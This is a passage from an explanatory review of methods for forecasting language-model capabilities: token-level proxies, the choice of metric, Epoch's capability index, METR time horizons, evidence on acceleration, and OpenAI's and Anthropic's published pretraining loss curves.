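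At each token, they computed ten basic scores. These include cross-entropy loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, the entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability), and top-k accuracy for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5. Top-k accuracy is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's k most likely tokens and 0 otherwise. They then averaged each score over the solution in eight ways:

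proxy = (sum of weight × score over the tokens) ÷ (sum of the weights)

The weights can all be equal or can emphasise rare tokens, common tokens, tokens where the model is uncertain, or tokens it gave a low probability. Combining ten scores with eight sets of weights gives 80 proxies.

The earlier sum, 2417 + 1964 = 4381, shows how much these can differ. If its four digits are the expert's solution, the smaller and larger models from that example get these values:

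| Proxy | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Top-1 accuracy, equal weights | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Top-1 accuracy, more weight on tokens the model found unlikely | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top-2 accuracy, equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model shows a modest gain, a large gain or no gain at all, although every number comes from the same probabilities.

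The researchers used the proxies to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics, programming contests, graduate-level science and other professional subjects. Three strong open models supplied the expert solutions, and the researchers kept those with wrong final answers, since real experts also make mistakes.

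They first looked for the single proxy that best matched the results on all six benchmarks. It was top-1 accuracy with more weight on rare tokens, and its average rank correlation with the benchmark results was 0.62. This figure is optimistic because a forecaster would not have those results yet. For a fairer estimate, they set aside two benchmarks at a time, chose a proxy using the other four and a random 60% of the models, and tested it on the two they had set aside.

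| Predictor | Selected with hindsight | Selected on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single proxy | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Combination of three proxies | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | – | 0.81 |
| Loss on general text, no selection needed | – | 0.36 |

The poor result for general-text loss fits the earlier finding that loss is a worse guide when models are trained on different data. These models also differ in their post-training, which can greatly improve reasoning without making a model better at predicting web pages.

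The learned combination is more than twice as good as general-text loss by this measure, but it requires existing results from comparable models on similar benchmarks. When Patel and colleagues learned the combination from only one benchmark, the average correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used. The test rankings also included the models used for selection, so the main experiment shows that the combination transfers to new benchmarks but is weaker evidence that it transfers to new models.

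### An 18-fold extrapolation

To test how well proxies forecast later models, rather than rank current ones, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the initial training of a single model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to checkpoints up to 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much training compute. One curve predicted accuracy from loss on general text, another from compute, and the third from whichever of the 80 proxies did best in a preliminary test on the early checkpoints.

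The table gives the error at the final checkpoint on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one percentage point. The lowest error for each task is in bold.

| Task | Proxy selected | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top-5, equal weights | **0.003** | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| BoolQ | Top-5, uncertain tokens | 0.037 | 0.111 | **0.034** |
| SocialIQA | Top-3, rare tokens | 0.016 | **0.011** | 0.025 |
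| Winogrande | Top-2, rare tokens | **0.010** | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| ARC Challenge | Top-3, tokens the model found unlikely | **0.022** | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| ARC-Easy | Top-3, tokens the model found likely | 0.049 | **0.001** | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top-1, rare tokens | **0.004** | 0.023 | 0.129 |
| MMLU | Top-2, common tokens | **0.001** | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| OpenBookQA | Top-1, uncertain tokens | 0.069 | 0.086 | **0.000** |
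| PIQA | Reciprocal rank, tokens the model found likely | 0.029 | **0.025** | 0.068 |
| Mean | | **0.024** | 0.059 | 0.055 |

On average, the proxy more than halved the error, but it was the most accurate method on only five of the ten tasks. Loss was best on three and compute on two. The proxy's largest error, 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, came on the one task where the direct fit to compute was almost perfect. Each figure is the error at a single checkpoint, so some of the very small errors are probably luck.

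In this test, the direct fit was hardly better than the fit to loss, which is a reason for caution about the result of Krajewski and colleagues. However, the two tests used different formulas and extrapolated over different distances, and Patel and colleagues followed one model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. Close fits again did not ensure accurate forecasts. On HellaSwag, all three curves had an R² above 0.9 on the early checkpoints, but the forecasts from loss and compute were about 10 points too high at the end of training.

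The plots for this experiment show accuracy against the loss or proxy value measured at each checkpoint, including the last. The test therefore seems to cover only the second stage of a forecast, from proxy to accuracy, while a real forecaster would also have to predict the proxy's final value. Compute has an advantage here because developers can usually set it in advance.

In a separate experiment, the researchers extrapolated proxies on the six reasoning benchmarks to about four times the training compute. The average error was 3% of the range each proxy covered during training. They did not convert these predictions into accuracies. The 18-fold test used easier multiple-choice tasks, so the researchers did not try a long extrapolation of accuracy on a hard reasoning task, the test that would matter most for early warning.

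Nearly all the selected proxies are versions of top-k accuracy, which scores each token as right or wrong but changes smoothly because it averages over many tokens. Scoring many small steps as right or wrong can therefore provide the smoothness that a forecast needs, so the usual advice to replace such scores with probabilities is too simple.

### The freedom to choose a metric

An analyst can reach different conclusions from the table by choosing among defensible scores (metric-choice freedom). Picking the most accurate of the three methods for each task after seeing the results would give an average error of 0.011, while picking the least accurate would give 0.084, almost eight times as much. Each method has a published precedent, and the choice for any single task would rarely look suspicious.

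Having many candidates makes the problem worse. If 80 scores were independent of one another and had no relation to a benchmark, the best would typically still have a rank correlation of around 0.55 with the results of 18 models. The real proxies overlap heavily and Patel and colleagues averaged over six benchmarks, so their best result of 0.62 is much stronger evidence than this calculation might suggest. But the result fell to 0.54 when they chose the proxy on some benchmarks and tested it on others, which shows that choosing in hindsight had inflated it.

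For the extrapolation, they limited this freedom with an inner validation split, which works as follows:

1. Set aside the final checkpoint.
2. Divide the remaining, earlier checkpoints into a first and a second half.
3. Fit a curve to the first half for each candidate proxy, and choose the proxy whose curve best predicts the second half.
4. Refit that curve to all the earlier checkpoints and make the forecast.

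The choice doesn't use the final result, so the test is fair, and a forecaster could do something similar in practice. However, the validation covers a much shorter stretch of training than the forecast. If checkpoints up to 80,000 steps are evenly spaced, the second half extends only to twice the training of the first, while the forecast extends to 18 times. A proxy can change predictably over a doubling of training and then level off or bend.

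The procedure selected a different proxy for each of the ten tasks. Some proxies emphasise rare tokens and others common ones, and nobody could easily have guessed beforehand which kind a task would need. Patel and colleagues state that no proxy was best in every setting, and that the choice can depend on the available benchmarks and models, the position of the inner split and the number of checkpoints in the fit. They did not systematically test how sensitive their results are to these decisions. Even with an inner split, the analyst still chooses the candidate proxies, the shape of the curve and the split itself.

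Krajewski and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they varied the largest amount of compute included in the fit. The two-stage methods needed a much higher cutoff than the direct method before their relative errors were reliably below 10%. A paper that reported only one favorable cutoff could make either approach look better than it is. Forecasters can reduce this risk by fixing the score, curve and cutoff before the larger model exists, or by reporting forecasts from every reasonable combination.

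### Ranking options and forecasting levels

Developers often need to predict which of several options will be best, rather than how good it will be. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions for the choice of training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, and measured how well the small models predict which collections are best for the largest. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of the 300 possible pairs of collections that the small models put in the right order. Random guessing would get half of them right.

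Patel and colleagues report that likelihood-based proxies predicted the ranking well, using 0.01% of the compute of the largest models. MMLU and ARC took far less compute to predict than HellaSwag, and SocialIQA was hard to predict at every scale.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduces rBridge, a proxy for reasoning tasks, on which models below about 7 billion parameters often show no reliable ability. rBridge scores a small model by its loss on a solution written by a frontier model, and weights the loss at each token by the probability the frontier model gave that token. If the frontier model gave 99% to the number "42" and 20% to an opening word such as "So", a loss on "42" counts about five times as much as an equal loss on "So". This weighting reduces the penalty for phrasing a solution differently.

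Koh and colleagues found that rBridge, using models of at most 1 billion parameters, ranked datasets with less than a hundredth of the compute needed by the best alternative they tried. It also correlated most strongly with how models of 1 to 32 billion parameters performed on six reasoning benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues then compared their own proxies with rBridge on the 25 collections from *DataDecide*. With models of only 4 million parameters, top-5 accuracy with more weight on common tokens ordered over 85% of the pairs correctly. To do as well with ordinary benchmark scores, developers would need small models trained with about 10,000 times as much compute. The researchers describe this as their best proxy and don't mention choosing it on a separate set of collections, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The best single proxy for ranking the 18 reasoning models instead gave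 more weight to rare tokens.

The results for rBridge changed even more between the two settings. It had been the best published method for ranking the text collections. When Patel and colleagues used it to rank the 18 reasoning models, its average correlation was only 0.33, slightly below that of general-text loss. They used their own version of rBridge with different expert models, which may have affected the result. The task was also quite different, because the small models in *DataDecide* share a design and differ mainly in their data, while the 18 reasoning models come from several developers and had different kinds of further training.

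A proxy can rank collections correctly without accurately forecasting their benchmark scores. Suppose a proxy gives 0.42 to one collection and 0.40 to another. This order is correct whether the final accuracies are 61% and 58% or 31% and 30%, but forecasting when a model will reach 50% requires a curve that distinguishes these cases. Koh and colleagues took a step toward such forecasts by fitting the relation between proxy and benchmark results on one training dataset and applying it to another without refitting, for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

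A forecast that predicts levels accurately may still be too imprecise for ranking. If two forecasts have independent errors of about 2 points each, their difference has an error of about 2.8 points, which is too large to separate collections whose results differ by 1 point. However, a method that overestimates every collection by 10 points still ranks them perfectly. SocialIQA may be a task whose levels are easier to forecast than its rankings. It was among the hardest tasks in *DataDecide* for choosing between collections, yet all three methods in the 18-fold extrapolation predicted its accuracy to within 2.5 points. If accuracy on SocialIQA varies little between collections, even small errors could reverse their order.

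## Trends across released models on different capability scales

The forecasts so far relied on a model's probabilities or on its training compute. Forecasters outside the AI companies rarely have either for the strongest models, so they plot the results of released models against their release dates. They most often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, or time horizons, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Progress on the ECI looks fairly linear, while time horizons grow exponentially. Readers could therefore form very different expectations about AI progress depending on which chart they see.

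### How Epoch and METR fit their scales

The ECI comes from a formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The link function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

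Epoch fits C, D and α to results for roughly 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, with many results missing. The scores depend only on differences, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 20-point gap between these models is a definition, and every other model's position is relative to it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, about eight times each, and fits

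P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 2.45 doublings longer, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so α is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or 0.57 per doubling of task length. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

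Replacing log h with C and log t with D turns the second formula into the first. The main differences are in what Epoch and METR put into it:

| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each item is | a whole benchmark | a single task |
| Difficulty comes from | the AI models' own scores | human completion times |
| α belongs to | the benchmark | the AI model, in METR's original method |
| One unit of capability is | a twentieth of the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | a doubling of human time, if the logarithm is to base 2 |

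### A straight line and an exponential

If capability C rises by the same amount each year, a plot of C is a straight line, while a plot of h is exponential because h = 2^C. The two charts look different largely because one plots a quantity and the other plots its exponential. The difference mostly disappears when METR's chart has a logarithmic axis.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results as well as from how long humans take to complete it. After shifting and rescaling, the models' estimated abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons.

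The formula does not guarantee exponential growth, because release dates play no part in the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. If AI models had stopped improving in 2024, log h would have levelled off. The formula explains why steady gains in ability look exponential in hours, but the steadiness of those gains is an empirical finding.

Two models can also have similar ECI scores but very different time horizons. In a table that Epoch AI published with the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93, almost the same as GPT-5, but its time horizon of 293 minutes is more than twice GPT-5's 137. The two horizons may come from different versions of METR's task suite, which could explain some of the gap. The ECI score for Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 146.6 to 152.6. Still, the ECI covers many kinds of benchmarks and METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, so there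 is no reason to expect a single curve to convert one scale into the other for every model.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four metrics. The metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which grows slowest, to a hyperbola, which grows fastest and reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them were a separate line for reasoning models (those that write out long chains of thought before answering), a line with one bend, and four curves that accelerate to different degrees.

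For each metric, the researchers fitted the curves to the earlier models and predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

The ECI, time horizons and mathematics all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described each trend best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because companies have not focused their recent training on the constrained conditions WeirdML tests, but also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

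Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that are nearly indistinguishable six months ahead can be far apart after three years, and the hyperbola has no value after its final date. The two-line description also needed hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before they existed.

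In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on time horizons. The two percentages would be equal if the ECI and log time horizon were linearly related and both analyses used the same models. The difference is large enough to affect a forecast, since a 40% speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, while a 90% speed-up would shorten it to 3.7.

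The April date is also slightly odd for an explanation based on reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. But if scores jump and then rise more steeply, a connected line with one bend has to start climbing before the jump to meet the later points. An estimated bend in April would then be compatible with a real change in September.

Early ECI scores are also very uncertain. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Using the central estimate, the index rose by 3.3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 17.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a more than fivefold speed-up. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its interval, the first rate would be 12 points a year and the speed-up would be about 50%. Epoch's own estimate uses many more models, but it depends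 on the same poorly measured early period.

### How fast time horizons double

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

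The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each of these rates to get from 27 hours to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work).

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 18 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 16 months |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 12 months |
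| Kinniment and colleagues, 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 9 months |

These estimates all use time horizons, so they differ mostly because they cover different periods. A forecaster who uses time horizons still has to choose how much history to include.

### Changing the success threshold

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. If α is the same for every AI model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. With GPT-5's value of α, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.45 doublings later than the 50% horizon, which is 9 months at the latest doubling rate and 17 months at the old one.

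In practice α varies, so the two thresholds can give different trends. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 49% longer than that of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer. The ranking of models can also change, as when Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 (110 minutes against 92) but o3 shared the record for the 80% horizon with Claude Opus 4. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the formula with one α for all models, which METR had also tried, predicted held-out tasks better than the original on 11 of 12 measures. Some of the disagreement between thresholds may therefore come from noise in the estimates of α.

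Horizons at very high success thresholds depend heavily on the assumed curve. The formula implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute for GPT-5, but that number comes almost entirely from the tail of the S-shaped curve, which few tasks can test. A few short tasks with faulty instructions or scoring could change the estimate greatly.

### Changing the tasks

METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR (2026) described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

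Comparing horizons across suites can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes on the January suite. Growth from there to the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 implies a doubling time of about five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The longer figure combines model improvement with the change to harder tasks, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

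METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method beyond software to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. Nguyen and Fithian note that, for questions about videos, METR found only a weak correlation between the time humans take and AI success. If long tasks are barely harder for an AI than short ones, a small gain in ability can move the horizon from minutes to hours.

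A milder form of this problem occurs within METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit a year, and a tenfold increase in task length normally adds one unit of difficulty but only a quarter of a unit between 3 and 30 minutes. The horizon would then grow from 3 to 30 minutes in three months and take a year to grow tenfold again, even though ability rose at a constant rate. The flexible curve predicted held-out tasks better, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Tasks longer than those in the suite may not follow the nearly straight relation found above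 30 minutes.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of these times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time, for example, doubles every horizon, which moves METR's line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 would still shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by more than four months at the latest growth rate and more than eight at the old one.

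An error that grows with task length would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. If METR's best engineers tended to do the longest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. A doubling time of 7 months would fall to 5.8 months if a measured tenfold increase in task length were really 16-fold.

### The argument that no scale has true intervals

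The Effective Altruism Forum essay that discussed FrontierMath argues more generally that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI and time horizons, provides an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Answering questions such as "is AI progress accelerating?" requires such a scale.

The link function, which relates benchmark scores to capability, determines the intervals between models on the capability scale. Epoch's logistic curve is the usual choice, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. The table converts these scores to capability with four standard link functions.

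| Link function | First gain | Second gain | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Normal (probit) | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Log-log | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.09 |

Progress slows by very different amounts on the first three scales and speeds up on the last. The last scale is a plausible choice because Krajewski and colleagues' formula for benchmark accuracy is a straight line on the log-log scale. Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces the effect, because few models are then near the top or bottom of every curve. The essay considers this a fairly minor problem for the ECI and notes that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking. But a high correlation gives only limited assurance that extrapolations will be accurate. In the earlier worked example, two straight-line fits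 with an R² of 0.96 were wrong about the required compute by a factor of more than 100.

The essay gives more weight to how researchers design benchmarks. They want tests that separate current models, and since 2024 these have mostly been tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. By the essay's figures, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have an α about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones. A fit that misses this difference could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose each new model is 1 unit more capable than the last, an old benchmark has an α of 1 and a new one has an α of 2. If the fit wrongly gives both an α of 1.5, models appear to improve by 0.67 units per release on the old benchmark and 1.33 on the new one, so progress appears to double in speed when the new benchmark replaces the old.

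Epoch's formula gives each benchmark its own α, so in principle it can distinguish these cases, but only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

The essay argues that METR's suite has a similar division. About a quarter of the tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer projects. Small gains have a larger effect on projects that require many correct steps, as they do on long answers scored by exact match. METR's formula uses the same α for short and long tasks, so steady progress could look faster once models move on to the long ones, which happened at about the time of the apparent acceleration. As evidence, the essay reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its estimated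 horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

If the essay is right, the same distortion could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons, so their agreement does not confirm it. WeirdML would show no acceleration because it is a single benchmark with a low α and was not combined with a steeper one. The same pattern would also appear if, as Epoch proposes, companies concentrated their new training methods on mathematics and programming. Nguyen and Fithian's models do not distinguish between these explanations because they also use one α for all tasks. A better test would compare old and new AI models on one large set of similarly steep tasks.

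One example in the essay is the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the 50% horizon from 293 minutes to 719.

| Scale | From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of human time | 289 | 426 |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 |

If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Measured in doublings, the upgrade is about a fifth of the progress since GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. The 80% horizon grew by only about 40%, or half a doubling, so the choice of success threshold also makes a large difference.

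The 719-minute estimate is also very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the best models already solve most of it. Cotra, who works at METR, still considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. METR has repeatedly warned that horizons on tidy software tasks do not translate directly to other work. Epoch accepts that the things people care about may not be linear in the ECI, but holds that the index is linear in capability itself. The essay rejects this claim, and it is hard to see what observation could support it, since capability has no independent scale to compare with the index.

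### What survives a change of scale

Rankings and the dates on which models passed a fixed mark survive any order-preserving rescaling, and so do time lags between models. On Epoch's table, OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 with an ECI of 142.3. The first model with openly available weights to exceed that was a Qwen3 model in July 2025, seven months later. The lag is seven months whether the axis shows the ECI, its logarithm or its exponential. (It may really be nearer five, since the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 141.7, well within the margin of error.)

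Claims about the speed of progress do not carry over from one capability scale to another, so "90% faster" describes progress only in ECI points. The same applies to the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that recent capability progress was about twice its earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

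The essay's objection has less force when the plotted quantity is what the forecaster wants to know. Hours are a ratio scale, so the claim that the length of software task models complete with 50% reliability doubles every 3.6 months can be true or false without any theory of capability. If the question is when AI will complete week-long software tasks, this time horizon is close to the quantity being forecast. It is a proxy when the question is about intelligence, jobs or danger.

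### Forecasting agent benchmarks by different routes

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores from public information. The inputs were training compute and release date, and the intermediate scores were Elo and PC-1. PC-1 is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, meaning the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. Elo applies the same logistic link as the ECI to contests between two models, and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning.

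They tested every combination on 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best of the later models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Route to the benchmark | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Known values of both intermediate scores predicted the benchmarks well, with errors of 0.068 for PC-1 and 0.080 for Elo. The large error for Elo with compute therefore probably came mostly from predicting Elo itself.

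All six routes use the same family of curves, so adding an intermediate score does not produce a better type of curve. The direct route fits an S-shape, σ(ax + b), to the input x. The two-stage routes fit a straight line, z = cx + d, and then an S-shape, σ(ez + f). Substituting the line into the S-shape gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also an S-shape in x. The two-stage routes differ from the direct route in the data they use. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the second stage to all the models but the direct route only to the few at the frontier, and the extra data may explain the smaller errors.

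The actual forecasts use release date and Elo because companies no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models. "Low" in the table means a simple set-up with basic tools, and "high" includes the best public set-ups.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Threshold | Date for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 (high), January 2028 (low) |
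| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 (high), June 2027 (low) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | – | 1, the expert level | December 2026 |

The choice of set-up moved the forecast date for SWE-Bench Verified by 22 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. The set-up was a larger source of error in the forecast than the choice of proxy.

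The best score on SWE-Bench was about 75% by August 2025, according to a comment by Aaron Staley on tdo's thread. A straight line in log-odds from 62% at the start of 2025 to the predicted 87% in January 2026 gives roughly 78% for August. The high forecast was therefore slightly too optimistic at that point, even though Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too conservative because they left out reasoning models. The score is weak evidence about the low forecast, which was for one deliberately simple set-up.

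The RE-Bench forecast also looks reasonable. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But that comparison is broader than RE-Bench, and the forecast's 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have fit it.

Cotra's forecast of the time horizon was narrower. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours at the end of the year, then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. The 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the year's software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original median, and growth at the latest rate would bring it to about 35 hours by the end of December. However, the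 new tasks are harder than those Cotra had in mind, and the same models might have had longer horizons on the old suite.

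## What AI companies' own loss curves show

Outside forecasters work from release dates and public benchmarks partly because AI companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded on 4 December with a loss curve going back to Claude 1 and capability scores for both companies' models, so anyone can now compare trends in loss and capability scores for frontier models.

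Both curves show loss from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which companies then train further, largely with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The published losses were measured before this further training.

### OpenAI's curve

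In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that people should track progress in text prediction because most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. To support this proposal, Pachocki released results from OpenAI's own test, on which GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, has 0.761. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. If the losses use natural logarithms, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes as the usual method, a million tokens would take about 163 kilobytes to store using GPT-4o and 137 using Astra.

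*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced), gives these losses and most of the Anthropic figures below. It also lists Pachocki's reasons for preferring perplexity to benchmarks. Perplexity covers a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark. It might warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before they start RL, which may bring its own risks.

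Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Setting such a limit requires some idea of what models can do at each loss. OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which matters because developers monitor that reasoning. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

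The curve bends sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to it for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November, the old rate gives a fall of 0.017 and the new one a fall of 0.117. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have missed most of the improvement, even though loss has a reputation for being easy to extrapolate. (That reputation comes from plots against compute, with the method of training held fixed. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would still like to see them against compute.)

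Some of the bend may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. The test text is a small, fixed sample from the company's own codebase, and recent models may have trained on more code than older ones. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 904, or 0.904 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.952. An uncorrected change could therefore hide progress and make the early part of the curve look too flat.

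### Why the companies' numbers are not comparable

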